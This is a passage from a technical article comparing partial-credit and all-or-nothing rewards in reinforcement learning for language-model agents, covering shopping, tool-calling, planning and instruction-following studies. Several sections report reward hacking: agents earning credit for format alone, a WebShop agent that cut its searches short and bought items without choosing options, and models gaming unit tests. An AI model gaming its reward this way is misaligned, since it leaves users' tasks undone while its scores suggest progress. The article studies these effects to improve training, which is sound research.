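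The reward that caused the stall initially had the higher variance. With the starting probabilities above, the variance is 0.82 when the mediocre output earns 0.8 and 0.19 when it earns −1. The higher variance later collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre output. A wide spread of rewards at the start of training reduces the number of groups without a signal, but it doesn't guarantee that learning will continue.

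### How long the delay can last

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues concerns the same set-up of one prompt, exact gradients, a linear softmax policy and orthonormal features. One output is best, one is mediocre but better than the initial average, and the rest are worse than that average. For any length of time $T$, if the best output's initial probability is small enough, training takes at least $T$ longer to come within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward when the mediocre output gets its true reward than when it gets the lowest reward.

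The proof follows the policy through the stall. At first, the mediocre output's logit grows much faster than the best output's, so the best output loses probability. This continues until the mediocre output's probability is within about $p^{14/13}$ of 1. The average reward is then almost equal to the mediocre output's reward, which leaves that output with almost no advantage. The best output still has a clear advantage, but its probability is now so small that its push is tiny. Under the other reward function, every output except the best has a reward below the average throughout training, so probability moves only towards the best. The resulting bounds are

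$$t_{\text{rewarded}} \ge c_1\, p^{-14/13} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{not rewarded}} \le c_2\, p^{-1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards and on $\epsilon$. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. The ratio that the bounds guarantee grows very slowly, in proportion to $p^{-1/13}$, so $p$ has to become 8,192 times smaller for the guaranteed ratio to double.

The full conditions are also demanding. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the mediocre output to start at 92% or more. With these rewards and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the full formulas give a lower bound above the upper one only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. A particular long text can be that improbable, but a task usually has many acceptable texts. The theorem therefore shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long,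 while the simulations are better evidence that a delay occurs at ordinary probabilities such as 5%.

### When the mediocre output helps

If the feature vectors are not at right angles, however, encouraging one output also changes the logits of others, in proportion to the inner product of their features.

If the mediocre and the best output have a negative inner product, every update towards the mediocre one lowers the logit of the best one, which prolongs the stall. Shang and colleagues prove that for some starting points the policy never reaches the best output, even though some parameters would give that output a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

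When the inner product is positive, making the mediocre output more likely also raises the logit of the best one. Shang and colleagues found that rewarding the mediocre output caused no stall in a range of cases where the two are fairly similar. If they are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre output can even be necessary, because giving it the lowest reward pushes down the best one too, and the policy never comes close to the maximum reward.

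This suggests that the kind of near miss matters for the jacket. An agent making purchase B finds the right listing but clicks on the wrong size, so most of what it learns from B should also help it make purchase A. If an agent habitually buys a similar jacket from another seller, rewarding that purchase might instead make it less likely to keep looking. No one has measured these similarities for shopping agents, and the features of a real language model change during training.

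### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use their analysis to classify reward errors, cases in which the training reward differs from an output's true value. The usual assumption is that every such error does damage. They distinguish five kinds, which the jacket can illustrate:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High reward for a bad output | Harmful: training may settle on it | A jacket that isn't waterproof gets full marks |
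| Middling reward for a bad output that is more common than the best | Harmful: training may stall there | A jacket in a useless size gets most of the marks |
| Low reward for a mediocre output that is more common than the best | Beneficial: training avoids the stall | A jacket one dollar over the cap gets zero |
| Wrong reward that is still below the initial average | Benign: the output doesn't attract probability | A very poor purchase gets 0.2 instead of 0 |
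| Wrong reward for a very improbable output | Benign: the output has little influence | The shop misjudges an item the agent almost never buys |

These effects depend on the policy as well as the reward. Giving zero reward for a jacket slightly over the price cap may help when the agent often buys such jackets and rarely finds one within the cap. It could do harm if learning to buy the overpriced jacket is a useful step towards buying the right one. The last kind of error is also harmless only for a limited time, because Shang and colleagues' proof requires the probability of such outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

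Whether an error is harmful or beneficial also depends on what the buyer wants. Scoring a nearly right jacket zero is a beneficial error if the jacket has some value to the buyer, and giving it partial credit is a harmful error if it has none. The mathematics is the same in both cases because both compare training with and without a reward for the near miss.

There is some evidence that the classification works outside this simple model. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, which are networks that score text, and used another reward model to stand in for the true reward. They checked whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted how much the language model improved. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when they ignored ranking mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the language model's average.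 But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so the classification leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Two constraints in one prompt

Shang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward directly on written instructions. They took 4,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and added the same two constraints to each, taken from IFBench, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 updates, each using 16 prompts and 96 responses per prompt.

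In one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The results depended on how often the untrained model met each constraint:

| Constraint pair | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One much easier at first | Learned only the easier one | Learned both in about half the runs, neither in the rest |
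| Similar at first | Learned both | Learned both |
| One much easier at first, exception 1 | Learned both | Learned both |
| One much easier at first, exception 2 | Learned both | Learned neither |

The first row shows the stall that the theory predicts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other constraints. For Llama, the unequal pair of constraints required at least five pronouns and required each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one.

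In the first row, success with the all-or-nothing reward depended on chance, because learning could start only if the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, since GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Suppose that half the runs succeed and always meet both constraints, while the other half fail and meet neither. The all-or-nothing reward then averages 50% on both the attribute-level metric and end-to-end success. An agent that always meets only the easier constraint also scores 50% on the attribute-level metric, so that metric would show no difference between the two rewards, even though this agent's end-to-end success is zero.

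Partial credit must do its harm before every response meets the easier constraint. After that, its rewards are all 0.5 or 1, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as the strict reward's 0 and 1, so the two rewards train the model in the same way. For example, one fully correct response among 96 would have an advantage of about 9.7 under either. The harm presumably happens because encouraging ordinary responses that start with a verb makes the rare alphabetical ones even rarer. By the time every response meets the easier constraint, there may be no fully correct ones left to learn from.

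The two exceptions show that unequal starting rates are not enough to cause a stall. One asked the model to start with a verb, as in the first row, and to count from 10 to 50, printing only the multiples of 7. The other asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. A model can add a list of numbers or names to almost any response, whereas alphabetical order affects every word. This could explain why partial credit worked for these pairs, but Shang and colleagues did not test it. In exception 2, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues observed that the all-or-nothing reward often fails when the model almost never meets both constraints at the start of training.

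The researchers tried several constraint pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour, so the results don't show how often partial credit causes a stall. The large groups also gave the all-or-nothing reward an advantage. If one response in 1,000 is fully correct, an update with 1,536 responses contains 1.5 successes on average. With five responses per prompt, as in several of the search-agent experiments, the same update would contain 0.08 on average, or about one success every 12 or 13 updates.

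### Keeping the ranking without encouraging failures

Garg and colleagues propose a change that keeps graded rewards but never gives a failure a positive advantage. They choose a minimum reward for a correct result, $R_{\min}$, and don't let the baseline fall below it:

$$A_i = r_i - \max\bigl(R_{\min},\, \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\bigr)$$

In the answer-comparison task the minimum is 0, so the mild error's advantage falls from +0.125 to −1. When the group's mean is above the minimum, the formula is GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation.

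The five jacket purchases have a mean average-style reward of 0.743. With a minimum baseline of 0.9, A's advantage is +0.1, B and D each get −0.043, C gets −0.186 and E gets −0.614. Every failure is discouraged, the worst most strongly. But the minimum has to be between 0.857 and 1. At 1, the perfect purchase would have an advantage of zero, and the agent would learn only from its failures.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and mathematics and tested each on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, in percent:

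| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

The new baseline did slightly worse on the kind of problem used in training and slightly better on the other kind. All the differences were under two points, and the test sets contain only 196 coding problems and 157 mathematics problems. Preventing GRPO from encouraging failures made little difference here, which suggests that giving failed attempts positive advantages is often harmless. The change also slowed early progress. Halfway through training on coding, the GRPO model solved 87.0% of the hard coding problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 75.6% for CoRPO. By the end, GRPO solved 81.7% and CoRPO 80.9%.

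The number of reward levels mattered more. In an earlier experiment, Garg and colleagues trained their method with ratings on both the four-level scale and an 11-level scale from 0 to 10. The four-level scale raised average accuracy on the training domain from 37% to 56%, although the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 85% to 83%. They suggest that very small differences in partial credit give a weak training signal. The experiment didn't include a 0/1 reward, so it doesn't show whether an even coarser scale would have been better.

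### From single replies to agent rollouts

Shang and colleagues tested only single replies of at most 512 tokens and left longer interactions to future work. Their theory treats an output as one choice, but a shopping rollout involves many searches, clicks and decisions. Two rollouts may differ only in their last step.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a limitation that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) formalises. In the group of five purchases, the average reward therefore encourages both B's good search and its click on the wrong size, while the all-or-nothing reward discourages both. Over many groups, either reward should still favour the good search because it also appears in successful rollouts, but only if enough rollouts succeed.

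Unlike a model giving a single reply, an agent may also have to choose whether to accept a near match or keep looking. Suppose an agent has found a jacket with one option wrong. It can buy that jacket or search for the right one, which it finds with probability $q$. If the search fails, it runs out of steps and gets no reward. Searching gives a higher expected reward under the average only if $q$ is above 0.857, under the product if $q$ is above 0.5, and under the all-or-nothing reward whenever $q$ is above zero. With a 70% chance of finding the right jacket, the average reward favours settling for the near match every time, although searching would complete 70% of the tasks. Settling is the best policy for that reward, so longer training would only reinforce it, and this isn't a stall in the sense of the theorem. If the agent could return to the near match after a failed search, the average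 reward would no longer favour settling.

Training with the loose reward raised full success in all four of Wang and colleagues' shopping scenarios, so the agents didn't stall completely at half-right results. Correct purchases were apparently common enough to persist alongside near misses. The strict-trained agents did slightly better in three of the scenarios, which could be because partial credit still mildly favored near misses. Checking this would require following individual tasks through training to see whether near misses became more common as perfect purchases became rarer.

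## Comparisons in tool calling, planning, coding and instruction following

Researchers have also compared strict and loose rewards for models that call software functions, plan trips and follow long lists of instructions. Most of these experiments measured only how often the model completed the whole task, not how many individual requirements it met.

### Two opposite results in tool calling

A tool call is a short structured text that names a function and fills in its parameters. To look up a flight, a model might call a flight-search function with an origin, a destination and a date. If the date is wrong, the call is useless to the traveller, even though the rest of it is correct.

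Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave such calls partial credit. They trained small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, each with a reference call, and sampled four responses per example. Their reward is

$$R = r_{\text{fmt}} + 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{par}} + r_{\text{val}}}{S} - 3$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct format and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{name}}$ measures the overlap between the call's function names and the reference's, $r_{\text{par}}$ does the same for parameter names, and $r_{\text{val}}$ counts the correct parameter values. $S$ is the highest possible sum of the last three. For one call with three parameters, $S$ is 5. The call with the wrong date scores 4 of the 5 points, so a well-formatted response earns 2.8 out of a possible 4.

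The team then made the reward stricter in three steps. The first required function names and parameter names to match exactly but still counted each correct value. The second gave no credit for a call's parameters unless all of them were right. The third gave credit only if the whole set of calls matched the reference. All versions kept the separate point for format.

The table compares the loosest and strictest versions on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. "Correct calls" is the accuracy on prepared questions, where the whole call must be right. "Tools declined" is how often the model made no call when no available tool suited the request. All figures are percentages.

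| Model | Training reward | Overall | Correct calls | Tools declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (untrained) | 19.4 | 16.0 | 82.5 |
| | Partial credit | 46.2 | 78.0 | 56.4 |
| | Whole call only | 36.7 | 76.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (untrained) | 33.0 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
| | Partial credit | 53.0 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| | Whole call only | 51.4 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (untrained) | 22.1 | 17.4 | 66.1 |
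| | Partial credit | 44.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 |
| | Whole call only | 36.0 | 52.0 | 61.9 |

Partial credit gave the best overall score for all three models, but for different reasons. The Llama model made far fewer correct calls when trained on the strict reward. The smallest Qwen model called functions about equally well under both rewards, but after training on the strict reward it called tools when it should have declined.

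That second effect may have little to do with strictness. Qian and colleagues tried several other changes to the 1.5B model's reward while keeping partial credit. The model declined unsuitable tools only 4.5% of the time when they added a reward for longer reasoning, and 16.4% of the time when they gave format as much weight as correctness. This skill seems fragile in such a small model, and the researchers report one figure per reward, with no repeated seeds.

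The Llama result fits the silent-group explanation better. At a success rate of 17.4%, all four responses to an example would fail about 46% of the time. But the 1.5B Qwen model started at 16.0% and lost only 1.5 points on correct calls, so the starting rate can't fully explain the Llama result. The format point also lets some groups produce an update even when all four responses fail.

BFCL also includes multi-turn tasks, which are the closest to an agent's work. No model in this comparison got more than 5.6% of them right under any version of the reward, so these tasks provide almost no evidence about the effect of strictness.

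Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 if both the format and the whole call were right and 0 otherwise. They compared this with two rewards that also paid something for a wrong call. The scores are BFCL accuracy in percent, on synthetic questions and on "live" ones that come from real use:

| Training reward | Earned with a wrong date | Synthetic | Live | Average |
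|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for format | 0.2 | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for format, 0.2 for function name | 0.4 | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |

The largest difference is on live questions, where the all-or-nothing reward led the one that also gave credit for the function name by 3.8 points, or roughly 50 of about 1,350 questions. Its lead over the reward that added credit for format alone was about ten questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking through superficial features such as the format. That is possible, but they compare only accuracy, and a count of well-formatted wrong calls would be a more direct test. They too report one figure per reward.

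### Why the two studies disagree

*MATCH* (2026), another paper on training models to use tools, contrasts the two methods by how finely they divide correctness, but the rewards used in the experiments overlap. The strictest reward of Qian and colleagues still gives credit for format. If its call score keeps the range from −3 to 3, a well-formatted wrong call scores one-seventh of the way from the worst response to the best. Under the format-credit reward of Zhang and colleagues, the same call scores one-fifth of the way. The overall scale of a reward does not matter in GRPO, so the two rewards are nearly the same.

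From that shared point, Zhang and colleagues removed the credit for format and gained 1.1 points, while Qian and colleagues added credit for function names, parameter names and values, and gained between 1.6 and 9.5 points overall. Both results could be right. Credit for parameters may help a model learn to fill them in, while a model that can already produce the format may learn nothing from credit for it.

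Both teams also tested giving credit for the function name. This lowered Zhang and colleagues' average score by a further 1.2 points. In the other study, the version that scored the function name separately from the parameters differed from the strictest one by +0.9, 0.0 and +2.7 points for the three models. That version also scored each call separately when an answer needed several, so the comparison isn't exact. Neither study found a large effect in this comparison, where the two overlap most.

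The starting models differ as well. The untrained 7B model already answered 77% of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, or 68% in another of their tables, so even a small group of responses will usually contain a success. Zhang and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen models with the all-or-nothing reward and found that the 0.5B and 1.5B models gained little, while larger ones gained a lot. Qian and colleagues varied the strictness only at 1.5B and 3B, though they also trained a 7B model with partial credit. Neither team compared partial credit for parameters with a strict reward at 7B, the experiment that would best help settle the disagreement.

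It can't be settled from the tests either, because Zhang and colleagues left out the questions on which a model should decline to call a tool, where the 1.5B model's score fell most under the strict reward. They also drew on a pool of up to 70,000 training examples instead of 4,000, and a sparse reward may matter less with more examples.

Both teams found that imitating a stronger model first was less useful here than for shopping agents. Zhang and colleagues scored 83.17% when they divided 5,518 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning, and 83.24% when they used all of them for reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B model scored 46.4% overall when training began with SFT on 400 examples, and 53.0% without it. A shopping agent has to learn a long sequence of steps, whereas these models mostly learned to produce one call at a time, which they could often already do.

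### Travel planning and model size

Planning a trip takes many tool calls, and the plan must satisfy many constraints. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark with 1,225 requests, the agent looks up flights, restaurants, accommodation and attractions in a database and writes a day-by-day itinerary. The benchmark uses the term "hard constraints" for those stated in the request, such as the travel dates. Other constraints are common sense, such as not taking two journeys at the same time.

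Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained agents on this task at LinkedIn with a reward that they could make stricter by changing its weights:

$$R = r_{\text{schema}}\,(\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 h + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 H + \lambda_5 P)$$

The gate $r_{\text{schema}}$ is 1 if the itinerary has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The shares of common-sense and hard constraints met are $c$ and $h$. $C$ is 1 only if the plan meets every common-sense constraint, $H$ does the same for hard constraints, and $P$ is 1 only if both are 1. The team compared three settings:

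- The dense reward sets all five weights to 1.
- The category reward counts only $C$, $H$ and $P$.
- The final-pass reward counts only $P$, so it is all-or-nothing.

A plan that meets seven of eight common-sense constraints and all the hard ones earns 2.875 out of 5 under the dense reward, 1 out of 3 under the category reward and nothing under the final-pass reward. Three of the five terms in the dense reward are all-or-nothing, so the plan loses more than two points for missing one constraint, and the experiment didn't test a plain average.

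Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 180 requests, using eight rollouts per request and 500 updates. They repeated each condition five times, which makes this one of the better-replicated comparisons. They then tested the agents on 1,000 other requests.

The strictness of the reward mattered far more for the 8B agent than for the 32B agent. With the dense reward, the 8B agent met every constraint on 39.9% of requests. Three of its five runs collapsed with the category reward, and all five collapsed with the final-pass reward. The 32B agent averaged more than 42% under every reward. Its results varied more between runs when the reward was sparser, but the differences between rewards were not statistically significant.

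The untrained models' scores may explain this result. Qwen3-32B delivered a plan for 41.9% of requests and met every constraint on 0.6%. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, but one pass through the 180 training requests would still produce about nine complete successes. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on every measure, so the final-pass reward probably gave it nothing to learn from. The dense reward would also have been zero until the model produced a plan with the right structure, which it presumably did occasionally during training. After that, the dense reward could score better plans higher than worse ones.

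Model size may therefore matter less than how often the model succeeds at the start. Testing this would require an 8B model that could already complete a few plans, for instance after SFT. Zhu and colleagues extended training with the dense reward, but not with the sparser ones, to 3,000 updates for the 8B model and 2,000 for the 32B model. The two models peaked at almost the same level, 56.4% and 56.9%.

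The researchers argue that all the settings have the same optimal policy, because a plan that meets every constraint earns the maximum reward under each. This holds if the agent can always produce such a plan. Otherwise the rewards can favour different choices, as they did for the agent deciding whether to accept a nearly right jacket.

The results also show that an attribute-level average can reveal little about whether a finished plan meets every constraint. Without training on this task, GPT-5 met 81.0% of common-sense constraints and 75.4% of hard ones. The 8B agent trained with the dense reward met 94.8% and 61.0%. The two figures average about 78% for each model, but GPT-5 met every constraint on only 21.2% of requests, barely half the 8B agent's rate.

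### Written instructions with many criteria

The clearest result in favor of an all-or-nothing reward comes from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark and training method from Meta. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations, each with a list of criteria, and kept only prompts on which a language model had failed. The average number of criteria ranges from six to ten across the three categories of prompt. A response succeeds only if a judge model marks every criterion as met.

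For training, the team generated more prompts and criteria automatically, trained a separate model to check responses, and compared three ways of turning the checks into a reward. The model scored 58.1% when trained with an all-or-nothing reward, 55.7% with a hybrid, and 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. With this many test prompts, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the 4.5-point difference between the highest and lowest scores, but the hybrid's position in the middle is less certain.

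He and colleagues report that their full method improved Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, by 6.7 points. If the 58.1% is that model's final score, it began at about 51%, and partial credit raised its score by only about two points. A model that already succeeds on half its prompts will rarely fail every attempt in a group, so it has little need for partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward also measures the same thing as the test. Partial credit could have increased the number of individual criteria met without raising the score, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

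Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, averaged for a different reason, which is that the judge makes mistakes. They trained Command R7B, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. During training, they used a language model as the judge instead of the program. In one condition, the judge answered a separate question about each item on a checklist, and the reward was the share of items it approved. In the other, it gave one verdict on the whole response. Before this training, the model scored 73.89% on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints.

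| Judge | Checklist average | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 80.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 85.58 |

The checklist was clearly better with the smaller judge and made almost no difference with the larger one. But the experiment changed both how the judge assessed a response and how the reward combined its assessments. Isolating the effect of strictness would also have required training on the checklist with a reward given only when the judge approved every item.

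Their analysis explains how averaging can help even when the goal is full success. They treat the update from a perfectly accurate all-or-nothing reward as ideal and ask which noisy reward comes closer to it. For a response that fails, the checklist is at least as close if

$$(1 - q' + \alpha' \Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $K$ is the number of items and $\Delta$ is the share of them that the failed response meets. The judge correctly rejects a failed response with probability $q$ and a failed item with probability $q'$, and $\alpha'$ is the difference between its approval rates for good and bad items. The squared term is the error from rewarding partial success, and $1/4K$ is an upper limit on the remaining noise if the judge's mistakes on different items are independent.

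Dash and colleagues measured these rates. When the smaller judge gave one verdict on the whole response, it approved only 47.7% of fully correct responses and rejected 66.2% of failed ones. When it judged individual items, it approved 87.3% of correct items and rejected 71.7% of failed ones. With seven items, the left side of the condition is about 0.32 for a response that meets three of them and 0.66 for one that meets six, while the right side is 0.34. The condition therefore holds for poor responses but not for near misses, which earn the most partial credit.

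That may be too pessimistic under GRPO, which rescales rewards, so a difference between two responses' scores matters only relative to the noise. With the smaller judge and a seven-item checklist, a perfect response scores on average 0.084 higher than one with a single miss, and the noise in each score is about 0.13, again assuming independent mistakes. With a single verdict, a correct response scores on average 0.139 higher than a failed one, but the noise is about 0.49. The ratio of difference to noise is about 0.65 for the checklist and 0.29 for the single verdict. With the larger judge, the ratios are about 0.61 and 0.55. This rough calculation matches the training results, in which the checklist's advantage nearly disappeared with the better judge.

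The analysis treats the all-or-nothing update as ideal and counts any difference from it as an error. It therefore leaves out another benefit of partial credit, which can provide a training signal even when every response has failed and the all-or-nothing update is zero. It also doesn't cover the risk that training settles on half-right responses.

The quality of the judge and the checklist mattered more than the method of combining the verdicts. After 200 updates with the smaller judge, the model scored 82.41% with checklists from the strong model DeepSeek-R1 but only 75.07% with checklists it had written itself before training. When the untrained model acted as the judge, training on DeepSeek-R1's checklists did not improve the model. Dash and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each setting, so small differences between their scores mean little.

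### What changes when a program does the checking

Dash and colleagues compare their checklist to the unit tests used to train models on code. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A loose reward would be the share of tests the program passes, and a strict one would be given only if it passes them all.

Unlike a language-model judge, a test normally gives the same verdict each time, so averaging has little noise to reduce. In their analysis, if every check is accurate, the single verdict matches the ideal update exactly, while the checklist has an error of $\Delta^2$ on every failed response. For a program that passes nine of ten tests, that error would be 0.81.

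The remaining argument for partial credit in coding is that a weak model may almost never pass every test. If so, the choice between strict and partial rewards should depend on how often the model succeeds and whether passing a few more tests brings it closer to a correct program. A program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on an empty list probably needs one more line, while one that passes several tests by always returning zero needs a complete rewrite. The experiments above trained models to call tools, plan and follow instructions, so they don't show how often either case occurs in coding. Models can also game the tests, which is a separate problem.

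### Which reward won

The table lists the main comparisons, including those with shopping and search agents. "Success at start" is the untrained model's end-to-end success. The search agent's figure comes from the beginning of training, and the figure for He and colleagues is the estimate above.

| Study and model | Success at start | Better reward | Measure and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | Loose | Correct calls, 22.4 points |
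| Qian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16% | Loose | Correct calls, 1.5 points |
| Qian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | Loose | Correct calls, 2.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 68–77% | Strict | Correct calls, 1.1 to 2.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0% | Loose | Complete plans, 39.9% against collapse in all five runs |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | No clear winner | Complete plans |
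| Dash and colleagues, smaller judge | 74% | Loose | IFEval, 3.4 points |
| Dash and colleagues, larger judge | 74% | No clear winner | IFEval, 0.6 points for strict |
| He and colleagues | about 51% | Strict | All criteria met, 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, shopping, Qwen3-8B | 6–17% | Strict (product) | Full success in three of four scenarios, up to 5.4 points; loose score in all four |
| Jayadas and colleagues, search, Qwen3.5-0.8B | about 5% | Loose | Exact match, 3.4 points; token-F1, 5.3 points |

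The all-or-nothing reward worked better when the model already succeeded on at least half the tasks. The loose reward helped most when the model succeeded on fewer than a fifth of them, and it also helped when the judge was unreliable. The shopping agents started low and did slightly better with the strict reward, but they are not a real exception because that reward was the product, which still gives partial credit to many failures. The 32B planning agent is an exception because it learned from complete successes alone, although it began with almost none.

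In this table, choosing the looser reward lowered end-to-end success by at most 5.4 points, while choosing the stricter one lowered it by up to 22 points and in one case prevented learning altogether. But partial credit sometimes stalled training at half-right responses in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

A reward can raise a measure it isn't directly based on, if it gives the model more useful attempts to learn from. When a loose reward did better, it did so on end-to-end success, not just on partial scores. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, which reported both measures, the strict reward produced the higher partial scores.

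## When the reward rises and the task is done no better

When the average reward rises during training, end-to-end success may rise with it, stay flat or fall. A loose reward can more easily rise without an increase in success, because it gives credit to attempts that don't complete the task.

Often the reward and task performance rise together. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks that require several tools, such as calendars, databases and email. The reward was the share of essential criteria that a judge model marked as met. On a separate benchmark, MCP Atlas, coverage of the criteria rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks that passed a 75% threshold rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Partial credit therefore did more than slightly improve poor attempts. But a task with eight criteria can reach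 75% with two of them unmet, so these figures don't show how many tasks the model fully completed.

One training run can also go through several of these outcomes. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In the two-constraint experiment of Shang and colleagues, the model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when given partial credit, so the reward rose to half its maximum while the rate of meeting both constraints stayed near zero.

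### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimising a proxy reward could make behaviour worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the kitchen is neglected. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a reward can safely leave out parts of a task only if those parts together are worth no more than any single part it includes.

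Unlike that robot, which follows a fixed plan, a language model samples its actions from a probability distribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

The average and all-or-nothing rewards never rank two single purchases in opposite orders, because a perfect purchase gets the top score under both. But they can rank two agents in opposite orders if an agent's purchases vary randomly, as in the example where one agent bought exactly the right jacket half the time and the other always missed one requirement.

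The proof generalises this example. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the agent takes that action there. Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically or one is constant, some small shift in those frequencies raises the expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. This can still happen among policies that already score well on the proxy.

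The definition is deliberately conservative because it requires only that a harmful change exists, even if training is unlikely to make it. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this is too restrictive and uses a base policy as the threshold instead. It also requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, so a reward that had little relation to the task from the start doesn't count as a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the base policy with the policy that maximises the proxy. For a language-model agent, a natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Trainers can easily compare the trained agent with that model, but training rarely finds the policy that maximises the proxy, so an agent that still outperforms the original model might fall below it with more training.

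### Learning the easy requirements

The WebShop experiments of Yao and colleagues from 2022 are an early example of a reward rising while success stayed flat. They trained small models to imitate human shopping sessions, then used reinforcement learning on the loose reward to further train the model that chooses what to click, but not the one that writes search queries. They tested the agent before and after reinforcement learning on 500 requests in the simulated shop and 100 requests on the real Amazon and eBay sites, where they scored the purchases by hand with the same formula.

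| Shop | Training | Score | Full success (%) | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1 | 45.2 |
| | Imitation, then RL | 62.4 | 28.7 | 38.9 |
| Amazon | Imitation | 61.5 | 27 | 53.7 |
| | Imitation, then RL | 65.9 | 25 | 47.0 |
| eBay | Imitation | 58.2 | 21 | 52.3 |
| | Imitation, then RL | 62.3 | 21 | 39.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in all three shops. Full success fell by about two tasks in WebShop and two on Amazon and did not change on eBay, but these differences were within the margin of error. The agent got better at attributes, where its score on Amazon rose from 60.7 to 71.6, and worse at options. The three shops don't provide independent evidence about training because the same trained agents were tested in all of them.

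The agent had also become hasty. Its average episode length in WebShop fell from 9.4 to 4.8, and it looked at fewer products. In one example, the buyer wanted white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent searched once, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size, and received a reward of 0.2. A human shopper took eight actions and received a reward of 1.

The agent could usually have found a suitable product. Yao and colleagues wrote a program with access to the hidden scoring formula that tried every product and combination of options in the search results. Using the imitation agent's queries, this program completed 84.2% of the tasks.

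The agent had improved on the easier requirements and got worse at the hardest one, and under the loose reward the gains outweighed the loss. It was not exploiting a loophole in the formula, because skipping an option never raises the loose reward. A product reward would give nothing for a purchase with no correct options. The training method also discounts later rewards, which may have favoured short episodes however the reward combined the requirements.

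These agents used much smaller language models than current agents do, and the same thing may not happen with a larger model. In ShopSimulator, training on almost the same loose formula roughly doubled full success on single-turn tasks.

### Credit for format and intermediate steps

A search agent has to put its queries and answers in the right format, or the search engine and the checker can't read them. Trainers therefore often give some credit for format alone. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested this with the reward

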